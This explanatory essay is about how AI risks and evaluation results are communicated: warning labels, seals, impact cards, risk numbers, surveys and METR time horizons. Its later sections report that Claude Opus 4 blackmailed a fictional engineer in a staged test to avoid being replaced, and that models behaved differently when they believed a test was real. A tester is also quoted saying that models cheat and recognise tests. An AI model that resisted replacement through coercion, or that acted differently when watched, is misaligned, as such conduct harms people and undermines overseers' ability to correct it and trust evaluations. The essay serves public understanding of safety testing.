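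The experiment didn't test these explanations, but its practical lesson doesn't depend on them. A company that adds a banner but leaves the flattery in place has little reason to think it has protected anyone. Likewise, if the pharmacy knows that its chatbot often fails to ask how strong the syrup is, it should fix the chatbot before writing a warning.

### Traffic lights, seals and energy labels

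Labels take less time to read than warnings, and people are used to them on food and fridges. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some carried a traffic-light label that supposedly showed how well the product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. People's trust in the product, their intention to use it and the price they would pay all rose from red to yellow to green.

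Pfeuffer assigned the lights to the products at random, so a product's colour had nothing to do with its quality. The experiment therefore shows that people understand a traffic light and act on it, at least in a questionnaire. It also suggests that people would trust a product with an undeserved green light as much as one that deserved it.

People rated products without a label about the same as products with a yellow light. If shoppers do the same, a company whose product would get a red light does better to leave the label off, so a voluntary scheme would fail to identify the worst products.

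The evidence on labels that simply certify a product is mixed. *Beyond Black Boxes* reports that they raise people's trust in an AI system, which makes people more likely to adopt it. But *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect people's trust in an AI system unless those people trusted the institution that issued the seal. A pharmacy that awarded itself a seal might therefore gain little from customers who didn't already trust it.

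Certificates can also make people less careful. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarizes a later experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Certificates at first raised their trust and lowered their vigilance, but these effects faded once people had used the system. Someone who uses a system every day may soon learn how reliable it is, but a parent who asks about a dose twice a year has much less chance to learn, so a certificate could leave that parent less vigilant for longer. Even an honest certificate could then do harm, because people would be less likely to catch the mistakes the product still makes.

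More detailed labels create other problems. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed 16 people about labels modelled on the EU's energy labels. Each label gave an image-recognition model an overall grade and colour-coded ratings for energy use, accuracy, speed and robustness. The interviewees liked how quickly they could read the labels, and one compared the experience to shopping for a washing machine. But one interviewee thought "robustness" meant that the model seldom hallucinates, when it meant resistance to deliberately altered images. Others couldn't tell how the overall grade combined the ratings, or what green meant for them.

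Most of these people worked with AI, and none was a complete novice, so the general public would probably misread the labels more often. Fischer and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't test whether anyone chose a better model, but they noticed that interviewees talked more about energy use after seeing it on the label. Whoever designs a label therefore influences what buyers care about. A label for health chatbots that showed speed but not dosing errors could draw buyers' attention to the less important measure.

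### Cards for people who have to decide

A card has room for more information than a label. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) presents a one-page summary of an AI system, designed with the help of 12 people in focus groups. The card gives the system's purpose and its risk class under the EU's AI Act. It also lists the benefits, the risks with a remedy for each, the people each risk affects, the data the system uses and how to complain. A QR code links to the full report.

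The researchers tested the card on 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who matched the US population in age, sex and race. Each participant read the card for one invented system and a full report for another. One system recognised shoppers' faces at a supermarket checkout, and the other read number plates in its car park. After reading each document, participants wrote an email for or against the system. Two of the researchers then rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had read.

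| Members of the public | Card | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the email (out of 5) | 2.92 | 1.91 |
| Average number of arguments | 2.34 | 1.57 |
| Average time | 5 min 26 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 63 | 49 |
| Share who preferred it | 70% | 30% |

Developers and compliance experts also wrote better emails with the card, and in less time. This is good evidence that a short, structured page helps people find and use information. But the ratings may overstate how much the card helped, because raters gave high marks to emails that covered risks, remedies, benefits and data, and the card has a section on each. A writer could score well just by following the sections in order. The ratings also measured how well people argued for their decision, not whether the decision was right.

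Developers often leave risks out of model cards, the documents they publish with downloadable models. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, examined 450,000 model cards. Only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those had copied the text from other cards. RiskRAG drafts the risk section automatically. It collects risks from the cards of similar models and from the AI Incident Database, and a language model rewrites them to fit the new model. It then links each risk to particular uses and to ways of reducing it, and lists risks that have already caused real harm near the top.

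In the first study, 50 developers wrote an email asking their manager to approve a model for a recruitment chatbot, and 74% preferred the RiskRAG report to an ordinary model card. In the second, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for a task in the media industry. They gave better reasons for their choice and decided more cautiously with RiskRAG.

Caution is only useful if the risks are real. Rao and colleagues compared the method's output with the model cards of popular models. It retrieved about three-quarters of the risks that the developers had listed, but only a fifth of the risks it retrieved were on those lists. They read the extra risks for ten models, found most of them relevant, and added a later step to remove the rest. A pharmacist would still need to cross out the risks in such a report that don't apply.

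None of these studies measured whether anyone suffered less harm:

| Study | What people saw | Compared with | What the researchers measured | Closest aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Cards about risks | "AI can make mistakes" | Trust, and confidence about when to rely on AI | Trust |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Warning banners | No banner | Views of the chatbot, and intentions after a conflict | Trust, decisions |
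| Pfeuffer | Traffic lights | No label | Trust, intention to use, price | Trust |
| Fischer and colleagues | Energy-style labels | Other documents about models | Comments in interviews | Knowledge |
| Bogucka and colleagues | A one-page card | A full report | Quality of an email, time, preference | Knowledge, decisions |
| Rao and colleagues | An automatic risk report | An ordinary model card | Reasons for choosing a model | Decisions |

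### Stating a risk in numbers

Most of these warnings and labels contain no figures for how often something goes wrong. Zhou and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable for a general chatbot, because people can ask it anything and nobody can reliably estimate how often a question leads to harm. A warning can at most show where harm is likely, they say. The argument is weaker for a product with one job. A pharmacy can count how often parents measure the wrong dose, and it can draw on decades of psychology experiments on medical and other risks.

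One of the best-known findings concerns natural frequencies. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot puts a warning symbol beside any answer that its filter suspects. Of all answers, 5% are wrong, and the filter flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. An answer with the symbol then has about a 30% chance of being wrong, though a reader might guess about 80%.

The problem is easier with counts. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong, and the filter flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 right answers. So 40 of the 135 flagged answers are wrong, or about 30%. These counts are called natural frequencies. They all describe the same 1,000 answers, so the reader can see that right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones. In a 1995 experiment by Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, students reasoned correctly on 16% of problems like this when given percentages, and on 46% when given natural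 frequencies.

For a single risk, the choice between a percentage and a head count is less clear. Bogucka and colleagues cite research in which people who struggle with numbers understood "3 out of 10" more easily than "30%". But a head count can be more frightening. Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor (2000) asked clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. About twice as many refused when told that 20 of every 100 similar patients would become violent as when told that such patients had a 20% chance of becoming violent. Perhaps a count makes people picture the 20. A pharmacy can soften this effect by also giving the number of parents who get the dose right.

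People misjudge risks more when they are described in words than in numbers. European guidance on medicines calls a side effect "common" if it affects between 1 and 10 people in 100. When Peter Knapp, David Raynor and Dianne Berry (2004) told patients on statins that constipation was a "common" side effect, the patients guessed, on average, that it affected about a third of people. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) similarly found that readers of climate reports took phrases such as "very unlikely" to mean probabilities much closer to 50% than the official definitions. If the pharmacy writes that wrong answers are "unlikely", one parent may take that to mean one in five and another one in a thousand. Putting a number beside the word prevents much of this misunderstanding.

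Organisations that leave out uncertainty for fear of seeming unreliable appear to overestimate the risk. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with more than 5,000 people, including one on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty but trusted the numbers and their source only slightly less, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. The numbers were about topics such as unemployment, so parents might react more strongly to a range for their child's medicine.

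AI researchers often omit estimates of uncertainty, even from papers for one another. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed studies of bias in hiring software and found that 75% of the results had no estimate of how much they might vary. They recommend giving a range and rating the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. An evaluator might say that the chance of a false answer is between 25% (the chance of two heads in two coin tosses) and 50% (the chance of one head in one toss). Wilson and colleagues also propose a standard report card for AI risks, but they haven't yet tested it on readers.

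### A public statement about the pharmacy's chatbot

Suppose the pharmacy has two results to announce, both invented. AILuminate graded the model behind its chatbot Good, with a violation rate of 5% against 6% for the reference system. The pharmacy also ran a randomised trial with 600 parents, who measured out coloured water as if it were children's paracetamol:

| | With the chatbot (300 parents) | With label and leaflet only (300 parents) |
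|---|---|---|
| Right dose | 240 | 216 |
| Wrong dose | 60 | 84 |
| More than double the right dose | 3 | 2 |

A marketing department might write, "Our AI is rated Good for safety and cuts dosing errors by 29%." Each part is accurate, but the sentence is misleading. Parents will probably take "Good" to mean good at giving advice, although the benchmark doesn't check doses. The 29% is a relative reduction, from 28 wrong doses in every 100 to 20. It would be the same if errors had fallen from 28 in a million to 20, and it doesn't show that one parent in five still got the dose wrong.

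The difference between the groups is eight in 100. Its standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20/300 + 0.72 × 0.28/300), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about one in 100 to 15 in 100. The severe overdoses are too few to compare. The pharmacy could publish this:

> We tested our chatbot with 600 parents, who measured out pretend medicine. Of every 100 parents who used the chatbot, 80 measured the right dose and 20 got it wrong. Of every 100 who had only the label and leaflet, 72 got it right and 28 got it wrong. The real difference could be as small as 1 in 100 or as large as 15 in 100. A few parents in both groups measured more than double the right dose. We can't tell whether the chatbot makes this more or less likely. We haven't tested it with parents of sick children, at night or in languages other than English. The AI model behind the chatbot also took a general safety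 test, with requests about things like weapons and crime. It broke the test's rules about 5 times in every 100, and the comparison system about 6 times. That test didn't check doses. Before you give any medicine, check the strength and the dose on the bottle. If your child may have had too much, don't ask the chatbot. Get medical help at once, even if your child seems well.

The evidence for these choices varies in strength. There is strong evidence for using numbers instead of words like "rarely", although it comes from medicines and climate science rather than AI. Giving both groups' results out of 100 makes them easier to compare than figures such as "1 in 5" and "7 in 25". The experiments on uncertainty support giving a range. Writing about doses rather than AI in general fits the finding that health-specific risks had more effect on trust, though the pharmacy can't assume that lower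 trust will help.

The last paragraph gives advice because readers of the risk cards were cautious but didn't know what to do. Zhou and colleagues cite a review of 127 papers in which frightening messages worked better when they also told people how to respond. The review supports including advice, though not this advice in particular. The statement doesn't explain how language models work, because such explanations had no clear benefit in the same experiment. It also has no green light or seal, since those might make parents less likely to check the bottle.

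The length is the hardest choice to defend. The paragraph on the general safety test is included for openness, but a parent with a feverish child doesn't need it. The pharmacy could show only the final paragraph beside every dose and link to the rest, much as Bogucka and colleagues linked their card to a full report. No study has compared these two arrangements for a health chatbot.

The pharmacy could test the statement in another trial, again using coloured water. It would randomly show parents either the statement or "AI can make mistakes", then show some of them a planted wrong dose from the chatbot and the others a right one. The researchers would count how many parents in each group rejected the chatbot's answer. If the statement led parents to reject more wrong doses but also just as many more right ones, it would have made them more suspicious without making them better at spotting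 mistakes.

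## What the public understands and how results are reported

Parents in such a trial would already have opinions about AI, formed from using it and from the news. Surveys can measure those opinions, but slightly rewording a question can greatly change the answers.

### Harms that people expect or have met

For *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked 3,513 UK adults about harms they had encountered. About two-thirds (67%) had encountered at least one kind a few times or more. False information was the most common (61%), followed by financial fraud and deepfakes (58% each). These figures don't show how many people were hurt, because someone who saw a fake video of a politician and someone who lost their savings to a cloned voice could both say yes. People also can't report harms they never noticed, such as a slightly wrong dose.

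American surveys mostly measure what people expect. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 40% of Americans rated generative AI as very or extremely risky for society, 32% for the average American and 23% for themselves. A newspaper could accurately report that four in ten Americans see it as very or extremely risky, or that fewer than one in four do, depending on whether it cites the risk to society or to respondents themselves.

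Questions about work produce a similar gap. In a 2026 Gallup poll, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, according to the Turkish news site Harici. But when the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026, only 41% of those with a job were at least somewhat worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

Harici also writes that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose to 39%, from 31% in 2023. Gallup's figure for 2023 was 40%, and it fell to 31% in 2024. Opinion is therefore about where it was in 2023, but Harici's readers would think it had become more negative.

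People also answer questions about AI in general differently from questions about AI in a particular job, so a pharmacy would learn little about its customers by asking about AI in general. The Next Web (2026) cites a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 17% of the US public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. But 44% of the public were optimistic about AI in medical care.

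Results from the US and UK may not apply elsewhere. Stanford HAI compared surveys from more than 30 countries and found that in most of those countries, a majority of people think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, though nervousness is growing. People in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic and the most willing to trust their own governments to regulate AI.

### Who should check AI, and what people want to know

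Several surveys asked whom people want to check or oversee AI. Verasight, which published *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), is a polling company, and Fathom (2025) is a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI. Just Capital studies what the public expects of companies. Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* reports a result from an Anthropic survey, and TechRound reports UK polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute.

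| Survey | Sample | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, summer 2026 | Requiring companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems | 89% support |
| Verasight | The same | Requiring independent review of those systems before deployment | 89% support |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, via TechRound | Nationally representative, UK | An independent AI regulator with enforcement powers | 89% support |
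| Fathom | 2,036 US interviews, August–September 2025 | Whom people trust to govern AI | Independent experts 56%, tech companies 50%, federal government 35% |
| Anthropic, via Futurum Group | Americans | Trusting AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used | 15% |
| Just Capital | 1,000 US adults, August 2026 | Who should oversee AI | Industry coalition 18%, industry leaders overseen by Congress 11%, not sure 20% |

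The three figures of 89% come from questions that make it easy to agree. Verasight asked how strongly people supported or opposed each regulation on a list, and its question about test results mentioned no drawbacks. Support would probably have been lower if the question had added "even if this delayed new products by six months". When Just Capital asked people to choose an overseer, their answers were much more divided, and a fifth had no answer.

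Fathom's survey found that 50% of respondents trusted "tech companies", while Anthropic's found that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI. A change in opinion is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The term "tech companies" may make people think of phones and search engines they like. Fathom also found that people trust independent experts most, which suits its own proposals, although that doesn't make the finding wrong.

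These answers show that people want test results published, but not what form they want them in. A developer could do what the 89% want by publishing a long system card that almost none of them would read.

### What members of the public add to experts' lists

In *Particip-AI*, Jimin Mun and colleagues (2024) asked 295 people from varied backgrounds to imagine uses for AI, then to describe the harm that might follow if somebody developed each use and if nobody did. This gave participants more freedom than a survey, in which people can answer only the questions that researchers thought of.

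Participants named harms that complement those on experts' lists, such as a loss of trust in AI and in institutions. They also worried about people turning to technology for problems it can't solve. Their views on what would happen without an application helped to predict whether they wanted it developed. Most safety tests don't measure what would happen without the application. Parents who helped to plan the pharmacy's tests might insist on knowing how families manage with only the label, which a trial's control group would show.

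In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the resulting rules overlapped by only about half with Anthropic's own. The public's rules emphasized objective, impartial answers and accessibility for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did. An evaluator could turn either priority into a test, for example by checking whether a dosage table still makes sense when a screen reader reads it aloud.

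The organisers kept statements with broad support across different groups of voters. This helps find harms that experts have neglected, but it excludes harms that people dispute. Participants in both projects also worked on uses and rules rather than tests. The Asia-Pacific red-teaming challenge came closer to letting the public choose what to test, since its organisers used participants' findings to build new benchmarks.

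### METR's time horizon

Far more people learn about AI tests from the news than from taking part in such projects. One of the most widely shared results is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from picking out the right kind of file in a few seconds to programming jobs of many hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, and AI models attempted them too. For each model, the team then fitted a curve:

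p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, p is the model's chance of completing it, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and zero into 50%. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon.

OpenAI's o3 had a 50% success horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon for 80% success was typically four to six times shorter. If o3's was five times shorter, or 22 minutes, the curve would give it a 93% chance of completing a five-minute task and a 22% chance of completing an eight-hour one. A model can therefore fail at tasks shorter than its horizon and complete some that are longer.

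SmarterX's *AI Just Crossed a Major Threshold for Autonomous Work (And It's Accelerating)*, an article on a later update, opens with the question of how long a model can work before it needs human help. It then reports that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks "equivalent to 320 minutes of human work". This is nearly right but omits the 50% success rate, and the opening question encourages readers to imagine an AI that works unattended for more than five hours. A manager who believed this might give the model an afternoon's work and never check the result.

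Kwa responded to such misreadings in a note that METR published in January 2026. Kwa first explained that the horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate. Models usually finish much faster than people do. Kwa also asked readers to take the error bars seriously. METR had put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons also vary widely with the type of task. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, and Kwa put one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

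METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the same correction in a list of common questions. In March 2026, METR also explained a modelling mistake. Fixing it had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Anyone who had quoted the old figures to the nearest minute would have had to change them, but the new figures were still well inside the old error bars.

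Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the measure itself, objecting that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. The choice of people does matter. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, so a task that takes a contractor 110 minutes might take a maintainer 6 to 22 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the contractors' times predicted the models' success better than the maintainers' times did, so the time horizon is a better guide to replacing a newcomer than to replacing an experienced employee.

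Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the skills models would need to speed up AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, described a limit on this progress. METR had asked models to design new AI evaluations,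 and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

The same article reports that the original graph was often misinterpreted, but it wrongly says the graph showed a doubling every four months. The original paper gave about seven months, and four is closer to later estimates.

### The blackmail scenario

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company. The company's emails showed that another AI system was about to replace the model, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. Fortune (2025) explained at the time that the scenario left the model only two real options, to accept being replaced or attempt blackmail. In one version, where the replacement was more capable but shared the model's values, the model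 chose blackmail in 84% of runs.

The engineer Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in testing was a fictional character at an invented company, but several headlines left out the fictional setting. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* wrongly described the target as one of the model's creators, and The Decoder wrote that the model had blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic’s Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail* gave the rate as 84% of "self-preservation tests", although the figure came from repeated runs of one scenario. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) had a more accurate headline, because a staged test can show an ability.

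The Ynetnews and Notebookcheck articles both made clear that this was a test scenario, so that qualification was missing mainly from the headlines. The omission matters because the behaviour depended on the scenario. Anthropic reported that the model strongly preferred ethical means of avoiding replacement, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, when it had such options.

Anthropic repeated these qualifications in June 2025 in *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. Fortune quoted the study's caution that real deployments usually offer "much more nuanced alternatives". The software developer Simon Willison blogged about another caution, that the artificial prompts placed many important pieces of information right next to each other. Mentioning an affair beside a notice that the model will be replaced practically suggests blackmail,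 whereas in a real inbox the mention would sit among thousands of dull messages.

It is also a mistake to dismiss the result as only a test. In the June study, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. The model's own statements determined the groups, so the comparison doesn't prove that its belief caused the difference. But it suggests that the artificial setting could have made the model look safer as well as more dangerous. The Decoder also quotes Anthropic's Sam Bowman acknowledging that Opus 4 "isn't as robustly aligned as we'd like".

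A year later, people had begun to confuse details of the two studies. *Root-Cause Analysis* (2026), a digest of a TechCrunch article, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% in tests before the model's release, but that figure came from the June study, after the release. The digest also reports Anthropic's explanation that the training data contained stories about evil AI, and says the company has changed its training to prevent the behaviour.

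### Reporting on the tests themselves

Readers who know how testers work can better interpret alarming percentages. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) explains several practical limits on testing. Testers sometimes get days with a new model instead of weeks, and they often share a connection that limits how many questions they can send. Larger tests also cost more to run. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and recognise tests.

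Other outlets covered the subject in autumn 2026. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), a CalMatters article on the public radio site LAist, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, published in *Scientific American*, Krywko warns that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

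Developers could make this reporting easier by explaining what their claims mean. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains unusually plainly that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built, which few readers would guess from the word "safer".

### Needless alarm and hidden harm

Some people worry that plain accounts of what AI has done will frighten the public needlessly. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. In the study, 97 Americans read extracts from published articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Another 718 people read neutral articles about AI, and whether the articles described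 the systems in humanlike terms made little difference.

A text can change people's opinions in a single session, and its content seems to matter more than whether it makes AI sound human. But one of the frightening articles warned that AI might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons", which is very different from a plain account of a test. The researchers also used different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the questions may have caused some of that change. The experiment also didn't show that the alarm was needless. Given the evaluation gap that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, people who lost some confidence in testing may have ended up with a more accurate view.

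The opposite worry is that qualifications hide real harm, though the evidence for this is indirect. Readers of climate reports interpret both "very likely" and "very unlikely" as closer to 50% than intended, so a cautious phrase can make a near-certain harm sound closer to an even chance. Small percentages can have a similar effect. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users and The Decoder's figure of 1.2 million people express the same estimate, but the percentage is much easier to ignore.

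Experiments by van der Bles and colleagues suggested that qualifying a result reduces trust in its authors only a little. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases about health research from British universities with 668 news stories based on them. When a release exaggerated its advice to readers, 58% of the stories did too, compared with 17% when it didn't. The researchers found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage. The study can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, but it gives developers good reason to put the essential qualification in their own headlines.

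The risk of hiding harm seems greater when qualifications pile up at the end of an article, or when they are so general that they would fit any result. A better test for including a qualification is whether leaving it out would change what a reader does. By that test, a report of the time horizon needs the success rate and the fact that the hours are the time a person would take, but not the details of the curve. The blackmail result can be reported in one sentence that is still alarming but lets a reader tell what happened: "In a staged test that left it a choice between blackmail and being replaced, an AI model chose blackmail in 84% of runs."
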